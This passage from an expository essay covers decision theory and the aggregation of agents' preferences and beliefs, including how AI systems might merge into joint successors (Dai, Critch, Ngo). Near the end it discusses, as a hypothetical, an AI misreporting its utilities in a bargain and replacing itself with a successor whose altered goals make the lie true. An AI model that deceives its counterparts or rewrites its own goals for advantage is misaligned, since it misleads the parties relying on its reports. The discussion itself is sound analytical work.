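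The agent might also make itself unable to deviate. Gustafsson objects that the original problem did not contain this option, and that it may have a price. People who build a merged agent may well have the option, since they can decide what the agent is able to reconsider. But if they have to pay for it, they are in the position of the couple who pay to lock in Atlanta.

Alternatively, the agent might change its preferences when it adopts the plan. Gustafsson replies that if an agent must change its preferences to avoid exploitation, that counts against its original preferences. This objection is just as strong against a couple, as the weights behind their plan show.

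The other two versions help less. One adds a second-order preference for steadfastness, which Gustafsson thinks belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences anyway. The other has the agent follow its plan unless it prefers to deviate, so it would not keep a couple in Atlanta if they now rank Boston higher.

### What the resolute couple concede

The couple's policy gives Alice 2.4 and Bob 8.4. The formula for supporting weights gives Alice a weight of 1/2.4 and Bob a weight of 1/8.4, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. These weights produce the following sums.

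| Option | 3.5 × Alice + Bob |
|---|---|
| California | 17 |
| Atlanta | 16 |
| Boston | 12 |

A trustee who maximizes this sum will go to California if possible and to Atlanta otherwise. When the job falls through, the trustee still prefers Atlanta to Boston and will not pay to switch. This requires no resolve, memory of the plan or interest in what might have happened. Within this plan, the resolute couple therefore behave exactly like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If they adopt the plan by changing their preferences, their new preferences can be the trustee's.

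The couple's departure from expected utility shows only when we compare this plan with what they would choose from a different set of options. If California had never been possible, they would have moved to Boston. A maximizer of a weighted sum chooses Boston over Atlanta only if Alice's weight is at most 1.5 times Bob's, and prefers Atlanta as the fallback only if her weight is at least 1.5 times his. At exactly 1.5, it is indifferent in both cases. No fixed ratio therefore produces both of the couple's strict preferences, so they do not maximize expected utility with fixed weights.

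If someone tries to exploit the couple by moving them from one set of options to another, Gustafsson's standard requires that the couple know about the whole series of offers in advance. The series is then a single problem, and they can bargain over policies for all of it. The Nash solution to that problem is Pareto-optimal, so if they carry it out, no other available policy would have given both of them more.

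The exploiter therefore has to surprise them. Suppose they had settled on Boston before anyone mentioned California. When the job comes up, they pay 0.1 each to change the fallback to Atlanta. If the job then falls through and they bargain afresh, they pay another 0.1 each to go back to Boston. Whether or not Bob gets the job, both are worse off than if they had kept the Boston fallback. If they stick to their second agreement, they pay only once, for a plan they considered worth the price. In either case the exploiter knew something they did not, and Gustafsson himself says that losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

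The money pump thus gives Alice and Bob a good reason to use a single ratio of weights for everything they can foresee, but no reason to use the same ratio for every set of options they might have faced.

### A sequence of choices that is worse for everyone

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, gives a related argument that uses no fees. It is directed at the ex ante version of prioritarianism, a moral theory that gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. This version applies an increasing, strictly concave function f to each person's expected well-being and adds up the results, so each further unit of a person's expected well-being counts for less. If one option gives everybody a higher expectation than another, the theory always ranks that option higher. Gustafsson shows that it can still recommend a series of choices that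 lowers everybody's expectation.

In his example, a fair coin determines which of two choices someone will face. After heads, the options are to give Alice and Bob 1 each, or to give Alice 1 + δ + ε and Bob 1 − δ. After tails, the options are the same with Alice and Bob exchanged. If ε is small enough, the theory recommends the equal outcome in both cases, so each person expects 1. If the unequal outcome were chosen in both cases, each would expect 1 + ε/2.

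The argument also applies to the Nash product. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of the two expected gains, and the logarithm is increasing and strictly concave. Maximizing the product is therefore ex ante prioritarianism with the logarithm as f and gains over the disagreement point in place of well-being. If δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, the unequal outcome after heads is (1.7, 0.5), with a product of 0.85, so the couple prefer (1, 1), with a product of 1. They make the same choice after tails, so each expects 1, although the other plan would have given each an expected 1.1.

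Lotteries reduce the loss but do not remove it. If the couple can draw lots after the coin lands, the Nash solution gives the unequal outcome a 2/7 chance, and each of them expects about 1.03. As with the van, the separate bargains waste something because they weight the two people differently.

A resolute version of the theory avoids the loss by calculating everyone's expectations from one fixed moment. From the moment before the coin toss, the unequal outcomes give a product of 1.21 and the equal ones only 1, so the couple would choose the unequal ones. Gustafsson has two main objections to this version:

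- The fixed moment seems arbitrary. If every person uses the first choice they ever faced, the loss returns when different people make the choices after heads and after tails. If everyone uses the beginning of time, some people may have no well-defined expectation, because they might never have existed.
- The theory no longer favours the worse off. After heads, it prefers to raise Alice from 1 to 1.7 than to raise Bob from 0.5 to 1, and everyone knows this when making the choice.

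Both objections are serious against a theory of what we owe to everyone, but they are much weaker against a bargain. The parties can use the date they signed, and neither promised to favour whoever turned out worse off. Bob accepted 0.5 after heads because he would get 1.7 after tails. Without an actual agreement, the first objection is serious again, and it then applies to Garrabrant's couple who lose the job overnight.

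### Does it matter whether a group can be exploited?

All of this assumes that being exploitable is a serious fault. Bales (2023) questions this assumption in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, which examines the argument that highly capable AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximizers because they would otherwise be exploitable.

The argument is incomplete even as a defence of the axioms, since nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk, however small the risk becomes. This may be foolish, but it is not a certain loss, because the agent gets rid of the risk in return. A merged agent that first maximizes u₁ + u₂ and then breaks ties in favour of Ana violates only continuity, so money pumps give Ana and Ben no reason to avoid building it.

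Bales also points out that successful groups can be exploitable. On a three-member company board, two members could prefer X to Y, a different two Y to Z, and another two Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Many boards vote this way despite the harsh competition companies face. Presumably the risk does them little harm, or majority voting has advantages that make up for it. Bales doesn't treat the example as decisive, and boards may well have other protections, such as control over what comes to a vote. But it does show that we cannot infer from a group's success that it satisfies the axioms.

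An exploiter would need to know the group's preferences, want to profit from them, and be able to offer the right trades. Someone who met these conditions could often use fraud or threats instead, which also work on expected-utility maximizers. Satisfying the axioms also has drawbacks, including the computation it requires.

One cost Bales identifies is especially relevant to a merged agent. If an agent builds a successor with more orderly preferences, the successor may spend resources on things the original agent does not want. Suppose Alice and Bob appoint a trustee with the fixed ratio of 3.5 to 1, and California turns out never to have been possible. The trustee will choose Atlanta and even pay for it, although the couple would have chosen Boston if they had bargained over the two cities alone. They could avoid this by waiting to set the ratio until they knew their options.

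Any behaviour maximizes some utility function if outcomes can be redescribed freely, a difficulty that also arose for the independence axiom. Bales concludes that it is empty to claim that AI systems maximize expected utility until we restrict the utility functions they may have. For a merged agent, Pareto indifference already supplies the restriction, because by Harsanyi's theorem it allows only weighted sums of the members' utility functions. The claim that the merged agent maximizes expected utility then has content, but the content comes from respect for the members' preferences, not from the threat of exploitation.

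### Whether the couple have a preference at all

Another of Garrabrant's critics objected to describing the couple as an agent with preferences. The critic accepted that people may have good practical reasons to use a procedure that isn't fully rational, such as limited information or better incentives, but considered such a procedure a rule for making collective decisions rather than a preference. In the critic's view, Harsanyi proved that only a weighted sum deserves to be called a group's preference, so the couple provide no counterexample to the independence axiom. Garrabrant replied by asking why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't.

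If the critic is right, the money pump argument loses its first premise. A rule that picks one policy from a set does not imply that the couple rank Boston above Atlanta in every situation, and without such a ranking they have nothing that could violate independence. The objection therefore implies both that the couple are not a counterexample to the axiom and that the money pump does not show them to be irrational.

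Alice and Bob, however, do have preferences. If they reapply their rule at every step, both may end up with less than they could have had, and each will regard that as a loss regardless of what we call the rule.

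## Compromises between agents with different beliefs

So far Ana and Ben have agreed about probabilities, as Harsanyi's theorem assumes. In Dai's second example of a failed merger, the agents disagree. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and the next day they may try combinations at $1 a try. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of a dollar at 2. Each has a guess that it considers 90 per cent likely to be right, but the guesses differ, say 1234 and 5678, because the AIs have different priors, the probabilities they started from.

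If they stay separate, each will try its own guess and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is better than 2. If they merge into an AI that averages their priors, the merged AI will give each combination a probability of 45 per cent. A try is then worth only 1.35, so the merged AI will try neither. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge. The 45 per cent figure holds if each AI gives the other's guess no chance. Even if each gave it the remaining 10 per cent, the average would be 50 per cent and a try would be worth 1.5, which is still less than 2.

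### Combining beliefs and utilities separately

Economists describe such disagreements with a framework that Leonard Savage published in 1954. In it, an option assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and each agent has their own probabilities for states and a utility function for outcomes.

Dai's merged AI forms its beliefs from the two AIs' beliefs and its utilities from their utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked which procedures of this kind satisfy four conditions:

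- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's utilities depend only on the members' utilities.
- If all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group's decision is always Pareto-optimal, where each member evaluates the options by their own beliefs and utilities.

Only dictatorial procedures satisfy all four, meaning that the group always adopts the beliefs of one particular member.

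*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) made it much harder for a group to escape this result by letting its beliefs depend on its members' utilities as well. The paper considers a single group with fixed preferences and assumes nothing about how it forms its beliefs, only that the group and its members all satisfy Savage's axioms. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives exact conditions for two people, in a setting where the outcomes can themselves be lotteries. One case it covers is that the two people's probabilities differ and neither utility function is a rescaled copy of the other, even turned upside down.

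- If the group is indifferent whenever both members are, it must have the same beliefs and utilities as one of them, or the same beliefs and exactly reversed utilities.
- If the group prefers an option whenever both members do, it must have the same beliefs and utilities as one of them.
- If the group must also prefer an option when one member prefers it and the other is indifferent, no expected-utility maximizer will do. Even copying one member fails, because the copy ignores the other member whenever the one it copies is indifferent.

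A short calculation explains the difficulty. Suppose Ana gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1, and that an option specifies who gets the painting in each kind of weather. If the group respects Pareto indifference and everyone maximizes expected utility, the group's value for an option is still a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities. But each expectation now uses that person's own probabilities, so the outcomes in the two kinds of weather contribute as follows:

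rain: 0.9w₁u₁ + 0.1w₂u₂

no rain: 0.1w₁u₁ + 0.9w₂u₂

If the group had one set of beliefs and one utility function, these expressions would differ only by a constant factor (the odds of rain) and perhaps an added constant. But they differ in other ways unless one of the weights is zero or Ana and Ben have the same utility function up to a change of scale. With equal weights, the group wants Ana to have the painting if it rains and Ben to have it if it doesn't, although neither of them thinks the weather should affect who owns it.

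### Spurious unanimity

One response is that the group should not always respect unanimity. Mongin (2016), written in 1997, calls agreement spurious when people want the same thing for incompatible reasons. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler 2004) illustrates this with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to dying, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than 5/6. Both can believe this, although at most one can be right. They agree to fight because they disagree both about who should win and about who will win.

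The AIs' wish to try their guesses is similar. Suppose the AI that guesses the right combination keeps the safe's contents. A try is worth a dollar only if the guess has more than a 2/3 chance of being right. Two different combinations cannot both be that likely, so nobody with consistent beliefs about the lock could recommend both tries. If both AIs try, at least one gets nothing and the other gets at most 3. If neither tries, they get 2 each.

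Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto condition to options for which everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that, for beliefs spread over a sufficiently rich set of states, this condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. (The weights on beliefs must add up to 1, but the condition alone doesn't exclude zero or negative weights.)

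A condition about agreed probabilities determines what the group believes even when its members disagree. The proof begins with an event that every member considers 50 per cent likely. Every member is indifferent between a bet that yields x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and the same bet with x and y exchanged. The group must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 50 per cent. From such cases, Gilboa and colleagues derive that the group's probability for any event is a linear function of the members' probabilities for it.

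Dai's merged AI is a group of this kind. It overrides the AIs' shared wish to try their guesses, which the restricted condition permits because they disagree about what the tries will bring. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to endorse the duel, not that they should not fight. Their argument works well for a public authority that has its own responsibility for the result. It is weaker in a negotiation, because an AI that expects 2.7 on its own has no reason to accept 2, even if an impartial observer would consider it overconfident.

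Unanimity can also conflict with statewise dominance, the principle that a group should prefer an option if its outcome is better in every possible state. If we measure outcomes by the sum of the AIs' utilities, keeping the dollars gives 4 whatever the combination is, and trying both guesses gives at most 3, so statewise dominance favours keeping the dollars even though unanimity favours trying. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, propose that a group should have to follow either principle only where the other favours the same option. Their rule is a mixture of a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own beliefs, and an expected utility calculated with the group's own beliefs and utilities.

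### What the group should believe

Even if a group may have beliefs of its own, averaging its members' beliefs is not always a good way to form them. Suppose one AI thinks a safe's combination is 1234 and another thinks it is 5678. Each gives its own guess 90 per cent, the other's guess 5 per cent and all other combinations 5 per cent together. Someone then tries 5678, and the safe stays shut. The first AI now gives 1234 about 95 per cent and the second gives it 50 per cent, for an average of 72 per cent. A merged AI that averaged the priors and then updated would give 1234 about 90 per cent, so the group's belief depends on whether it averages before or after updating.

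*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) avoids this by requiring the group to maximize expected utility and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, the only rules that meet these requirements combine utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric average, which raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them across members, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example with equal weights, the merged AI gives 1234 a probability of about 81 per cent in either order. This solves the problem of updating, but the merged AI will still refuse to try either combination before the news arrives.

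Pivato and Tchouante (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. They argue that one theorem should not have to settle both what a group should believe, which is a question about evidence, and how it should weigh its members' interests, which is a question of ethics. They also discuss a case that the restricted Pareto condition handles badly, which they call complementary ignorance. For example, suppose Ana and Ben have lost a key. At first they both think it is equally likely to be in the hall or the kitchen, and three times as likely to be in either one as in the attic. Ana searches the kitchen and Ben searches the hall, but neither finds the key or tells the other. Both now give a probability of 3/4 to the key being downstairs, Ana because it might be in the hall and Ben because it might be in the kitchen. Under the restricted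 condition, the group must follow their shared preference for looking downstairs, even though their combined evidence shows that the key is in the attic.

Pivato and Tchouante therefore use a Pareto condition that applies only to events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree. Ana and Ben may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but they will give nearly the same probability to its sixth decimal place being even. Under some technical assumptions, a condition on the limit of such cases implies that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, without constraining the group's beliefs. A separate condition covers options with only two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees on how to rank the two outcomes. If all the agents maximize expected utility, this condition makes the group's beliefs a weighted average of its members' beliefs but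 does not constrain its utilities.

A group could also keep several priors instead of settling on one. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, Alon and Gayer (2016) have society evaluate each option by the lowest expected utility that any of its priors gives. If the AIs merged this way and kept both priors, the merged AI would be even less willing to try a combination, since one of the priors always gives that combination little or no chance. The merged AI would also not be an expected-utility maximizer.

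### Critch's theorem

A merged agent can keep the full Pareto condition if it does not have to form a single belief about the world. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players who build a machine to act for them. The machine alternates between receiving an observation and acting, for a fixed number of steps. Each player has a utility function and a model of how the environment works and what the machine will observe. The players choose the machine's policy in advance. Critch calls a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both players, each judging by their own model.

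The derivation follows Armstrong's proof about policies, with what the machine has observed in place of the game. The machine can choose between policies at random, so a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some nonnegative weights that are not both zero, it maximizes

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

where E₁ is the expectation by player 1's beliefs and E₂ the expectation by player 2's.

Next, consider the situation after the machine has seen some history h of observations and taken some actions. Let P₁(h) and P₂(h) be the probabilities that the players' priors gave to these observations, given the actions. The part of the sum that the machine can still affect is

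w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h].

To maximize the whole sum, the machine must maximize this part after every possible history. Each player's weight is then their initial weight multiplied by the probability their prior assigned to what the machine has seen.

In Armstrong's theorem, the ratio of the weights stayed the same because both agents gave each game the same probability, so the probabilities cancelled. They do not cancel when the agents' beliefs differ. Critch's formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum if the agents share beliefs.

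Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and have the beliefs about rain described above.

| | Ana | Ben | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| Prior probability of rain | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Weight after rain | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 to 1 |
| Weight after no rain | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1 to 9 |

A trustee who follows the theorem gives Ana the painting if it rains, because her utility then counts nine times as heavily as Ben's, and gives it to Ben if it stays dry. This amounts to a bet on the weather, and each believes they have a 90 per cent chance of getting the painting, compared with 50 per cent from a coin toss. A merger on these terms would also be acceptable to Dai's AIs. With equal weights, the merged AI spends one dollar on each guess and gives the contents to whichever AI guessed correctly, so each expects 2.7, the same as it would alone.

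For the painting, a trustee with fixed equal weights is indifferent between Ana and Ben and could carry out the bet by using the weather to break the tie. Critch gives an example in which tie-breaking cannot produce the compromise. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 per cent chance of looking red to the robot's sensors and a 10 per cent chance of looking green, and Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 27, more than the 20 from half a cake.

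No robot with fixed weights can match this. If Alice's share of the total weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always halves the cake. If her share is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if her share is above 2/3, Alice does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot may either halve the cake or give all of it to the favoured person, so the other person never gets more than half. In every case, at least one of them expects less than 27.

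The bet on the cake is another case of spurious unanimity. Whatever colour the robot sees, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, although halving the cake would have given them 20 each. If Alice and Bob had the same belief about the colour, at least one of them would prefer to halve the cake. Critch's result shows what two people must do if they keep their different beliefs and want to leave no improvement unused by their own standards, but it doesn't show that they are right to keep those beliefs.

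Critch makes the demanding assumption that the players know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account, so neither wants to change their mind. If Alice knows that Bob has tested the sensor and she hasn't, she should learn from him before she bets with him. Critch suggests that she might offer him a larger weight in exchange for what he knows. Players may also have an incentive to misreport their beliefs, their utilities or what they would do without an agreement. As with Armstrong's theorem, the players still need a bargain to set the initial weights.

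### Two principals on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent on this principle and ran it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simulated grid that an agent crosses one square at a time. The agent acts for two principals. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 0.2 probability of slipping on the ice and taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

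When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned after eight moves and went to goal 1. Principal 1 was certain that each move would succeed, while principal 2 gave it a probability of 0.8. Each success therefore multiplied the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by 1.25, and eight successes multiplied it by about 6. When the ice was slippery, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so principal 1's weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

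Desai and colleagues also asked how the losing principal would have judged its prospects as the agent moved. At each point, they ran 100 simulations from the agent's current position, using the losing principal's model of the ice. In the world without slips, principal 2 would have expected a good chance of success until the agent turned, and a much lower one afterwards. In the slippery world, principal 1 would have known after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1. A principal in either position may want to end the agreement.

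These runs confirm that software can follow the theorem, but they don't show whether real parties would accept such terms, because the principals were only models. They do illustrate the risk of being certain. Principal 1 gave slips a probability of exactly zero, so one slip removed all of its influence, and no number of later successful moves could restore it. If it had allowed even a 1 per cent chance of a slip, it would have kept some weight.

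### One maximizer in a larger world

Formally, Critch's machine still maximizes expected utility. To show this, he adds to the description of the world a variable B that nobody ever observes. B equals 1 with probability w₁ and 2 with probability w₂, where the weights add up to 1. If B is 1, the world works as player 1 believes and the utility function is U₁; if B is 2, player 2's beliefs and U₂ apply instead.

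The expected utility of a policy in this larger world is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], the sum that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes. The machine can update its probabilities for B by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and these probabilities are proportional to the players' changing weights. After rain, Ana's share of the weight and the probability that B favours her are both 0.9.

The representation has some content because it excludes many policies. For example, no choice of weights makes it best to halve Alice and Bob's cake whatever its colour. The earlier worry was that we could make almost any ranking fit the expected utility formula by naming the lottery in each outcome, but here we add only one variable with two values. The machine's ranking of lotteries over policies satisfies the independence axiom, and the machine is dynamically consistent, so its changing weights don't expose it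 to money pumps.

The probabilities are harder to interpret as beliefs. With equal weights, the machine gives rain a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 per cent. If we double the numbers on Ana's utility scale and halve her weight relative to Ben's to compensate, her weight becomes 1/3 and his 2/3. The machine now gives rain a probability of about 37 per cent, although it acts exactly as before. A belief about the weather should not depend on the units we use to measure how much Ana likes a painting.

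Mongin had already identified this problem in a more general form. If the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world in any way, a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities satisfies every Pareto condition, and the impossibility disappears. But Mongin writes that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox," because the group's preferences no longer determine its probabilities. We can raise the probability of a state and lower the utilities in that state proportionally without changing the group's preferences.

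He therefore also tested a theory that recovers the probabilities from what each agent would prefer if it held some other, specified belief. He found that a local version of the impossibility still holds. Suppose two members both prefer the same option in at least one case, and the group sides with a member whenever the other is indifferent. Then, for each state, either the group and both members assign it the same probability, or all three have the same utility function in that state, up to scale.

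Critch calls B "merely a fiction". B ties a question of fact (whose model is right) to a question of value (whose utility function the machine should pursue), and the players may see no connection between the two. Critch suggests that someone who approximately followed such a policy might feel they were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world. But this is speculation about human psychology, and it gives Alice and Bob no reason to think that the colour of a cake shows who deserves it.

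Whether the safe example supports Dai's conclusion therefore depends on what we require of a rational agent. If the merged AI must have one belief about the combination and one utility function for who gets the contents, the two AIs are right to refuse to merge. If it only has to maximize expected utility in some larger world, they can merge into a rational agent that tries both guesses.

The difference also affects how the merged agent uses its resources. Suppose Alice and Bob's robot can see the colour of the cake only if it switches on a sensor, which lowers each person's utility by 1. With equal weights, Critch's robot will switch it on, because each of them expects 26 from the bet and only 20 without it. A robot with one belief and one utility function for the cake would never switch it on, because it can't learn from the colour how much anyone will enjoy the cake.

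## Coalitions that do not become a single maximizer

Alice and Bob can build Critch's robot only if they know each other's utilities and beliefs, can give the robot any policy, and trust it to carry that policy out. Agents who lack this knowledge or trust have fewer compromises to choose from. In 2025, Ngo argued that such agents will usually keep power divided among themselves instead of merging into a maximizer.

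### Keeping power divided

Ngo's main objection is that once Alice and Bob have merged into a maximizer, nothing protects their interests separately. The merged agent keeps only a utility function and a weight for each of them. It uses these even for decisions they did not foresee, and neither of them can object. Outsiders can exploit this. If Alice's allies offer the merged agent cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, an agent with equal weights may spend what used to be Bob's money on pies for Alice.

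Ngo compares the problem to a marriage. If each spouse makes some decisions alone, without time to talk first, their choices may clash. They could avoid this and reach the Pareto frontier by letting one spouse decide everything while taking full account of the other's utility. But the other spouse will refuse, because someone with all the power has little reason to keep considering anyone else. Both therefore keep some power and accept some inefficiency. Ngo thinks countries do the same when they put up with the inefficiency of democracy.

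One critic argued that agents would always replace a wasteful merger with one on the Pareto frontier. Ngo replies that the better merger may not be available. If the agents can only build arrangements out of themselves, and each can lie or break its word, their feasible set is smaller than in the earlier bargains.

He therefore looks for incentive-compatible procedures, which each member does best by following. His favourite example is the rule that one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Ana likes only chocolate, Ben likes both equally, and the whole cake is worth 1 to each. The Nash solution gives Ana the chocolate and Ben the vanilla, for utilities of (1, 0.5). If Ana has to cut without knowing Ben's tastes, she can protect herself by putting half of each flavour in each piece, and both get 0.5. Neither had to trust the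 other or report a utility, but Ana lost half of what she could have had. (If she knows Ben's tastes, she can cut almost exactly between the flavours and leave just enough chocolate with the vanilla to make him take that piece. So the cutter does not always do best by cutting the cake into pieces she values equally.)

Other simple procedures put each member in charge of one type of decision, pick a member at random to make each decision, or let one member choose who decides. All of them give the members some control over problems they never discussed. Ngo suggests that agents could use the Nash solution to choose between procedures rather than outcomes, but he knows of little work on how to do this.

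For larger coalitions, Ngo proposes different procedures for predictions, actions and values. If a group averages its members' predictions, weighted by confidence, members can gain influence by overstating their confidence. In a prediction market, they instead buy shares in claims they consider underpriced and lose money when they are wrong. Ngo regards Critch's theorem as evidence that bargainers would agree on something like a prediction market, since Critch's players also bet their influence on their beliefs. This evidence is weak, because those players already know each other's beliefs and do not need a market to reveal them.

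Markets are less suitable for choosing actions than for making predictions. Someone can profit by predicting one part of a plan, but carrying out the plan requires control of every part. Ngo therefore suggests an auction in which members bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and collect the reward. A member who exaggerates a plan's value will pay too much for it.

When the disagreement is about values, no later event can reveal who was right, so he suggests a vote by random ballot, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If Ana and Ben each vote to have the painting, the ballot is the same as the fair coin toss, and neither can do better by voting for something else.

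Ngo likes that random ballots also encourage compromise. Suppose Ana and Ben could give the painting to their sister, whom they often visit, and each values this at 0.6. If both vote for the sister, each gets 0.6 instead of an expected 0.5. But if Ana votes for the sister and Ben votes for himself, he expects 0.8 and she expects 0.3. The compromise therefore needs an enforceable agreement, which the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary. Ngo himself notes that members who expect to bargain over their votes also have a reason to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

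### Combining agents by multiplying probabilities

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalize part of this programme. They represent an agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, which stands for both what the agent predicts and what it tries to bring about. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this utility because developers train most neural networks to maximize expected log-probability.

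The simplest way to combine two agents is linear pooling, which averages their probabilities. Logarithmic pooling uses the weighted geometric average that Dietrich's theorem requires for beliefs. With a weight of w for the first agent and 1 − w for the second, the group gives outcome o a probability proportional to

P₁(o)ʷP₂(o)¹⁻ʷ.

The logarithm of this expression is a weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, which is Harsanyi's form. But the group chooses at random, with higher-sum outcomes more likely, rather than always picking the outcome with the highest sum.

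An agent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. Suppose Ana picks pizza for dinner 90 per cent of the time, pasta 9 per cent and curry 1 per cent. Ben also picks pizza 90 per cent of the time, but he picks pasta 1 per cent and curry 9 per cent. With equal weights, the two kinds of pooling give these results.

| | Pizza | Pasta | Curry | Ana's expected utility |
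|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana decides alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 |
| Linear pooling | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 94% | 3% | 3% | −0.32 |
| Pizza every time | 100% | 0% | 0% | −0.11 |

Ben's expected utility is the same as Ana's in each of the last three rows, by symmetry. Both gain from logarithmic pooling because it concentrates probability on the dinner they both like.

Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling cannot make every member strictly better off. An agent gains only if the group's distribution has lower entropy (is less spread out) than its own. An average of several distributions has at least as much entropy as the lowest-entropy distribution among them, so at least one member does not gain. They compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random, which is also how the coin-toss merger works.

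With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling cannot make both agents gain either. The group's probability for the first outcome lies between the two agents' probabilities. Pooling therefore lowers the higher probability, which benefits that agent only if it was below one half, and raises the lower one, which benefits the other agent only if it was above one half. These conditions cannot both hold. With three or more outcomes, as in the dinner example, everyone can gain. Even then, some agents are incompatible under any weights, and an agent may gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses.

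These results have limited bearing on bargaining because the theorems compare the group with each agent deciding alone, whereas bargainers compare an agreement with having no agreement. Ana would rather decide alone who gets the painting, but she still prefers a coin toss to losing it to the museum. The last row of the table also shows that a maximizer of the weighted sum would serve both agents better than the pool does, since it would order pizza every time. So the theorems describe when agents that act at random can all benefit from combining, but they do not give expected-utility maximizers a reason to avoid merging into a single maximizer.

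Logarithmic pooling also does not solve the problem of honesty. Because it multiplies probabilities, a member can nearly veto an outcome by reporting a tiny probability for it. If Ana claims to choose curry once in 10,000 dinners instead of once in 100, the group's probability of curry falls from 3 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) translates an impossibility result about automated market makers (programs that set prices for traders) into one about how open logarithmic pools are to manipulation.

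### Building the successor together

Agents would have less need to keep power divided if they could verify what they were building. Dai had in mind a single check, which he thought would be much easier than checking the code of an AI that is already running. It would spare two AIs the agency costs that merged companies face, which are the continuing expense of getting managers and staff to pursue the owners' goals.

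Dai later described a method for this, which he credited to Tim Freeman. To prove that it runs certain code, an AI agrees to let a new AI replace it, and both sides monitor the construction. For a merger, the steps are:

1. The two AIs exchange proposals until they agree on a joint decision algorithm.
2. They build a new AI that runs it, and each checks the construction.
3. They transfer all their resources to the new AI and shut down.

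One of the AIs might try to cheat by keeping its resources at the last step. To remove this temptation, they can program the successor to carry out the compromise only if both transfer everything. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that AI would. Once both have transferred everything, neither original AI remains to back out of the agreement.

Dai's supporters concede that they are assuming the necessary technology. A sceptic asked for a demonstration with two simple programs in a formal setting and received a description of the steps above.

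Ngo accepts that the method works for AIs whose code contains an explicit utility function. But if an AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the two sides can confirm which network they have installed without knowing what it will pursue. Even if they could isolate the parts of the networks that evaluate outcomes and optimize a weighted average of the results, they would still have to look inside those parts to set the weights, since an AI could double every value it assigns to outcomes without changing its behavior.

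### Lying about what one wants

Supervised construction proves what the successor will do, but not that either side was honest when they bargained over its goals. In the field example, Ana's utility was the square root of her share, and the Nash solution gave her a third of the field. If she claims that her utility equals her share, as Ben's does, the Nash solution gives her half. Her true utility rises from about 0.58 to 0.71, and Ben's falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

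Ngo points out that an agent can even make such a lie true. Suppose one AI says it should get more cake because it becomes very angry without cake. It can then use the construction process to replace itself with an AI that does become angry, and present the result as proof of what it wanted all along. This changes its goals, but the extra cake may be worth it.

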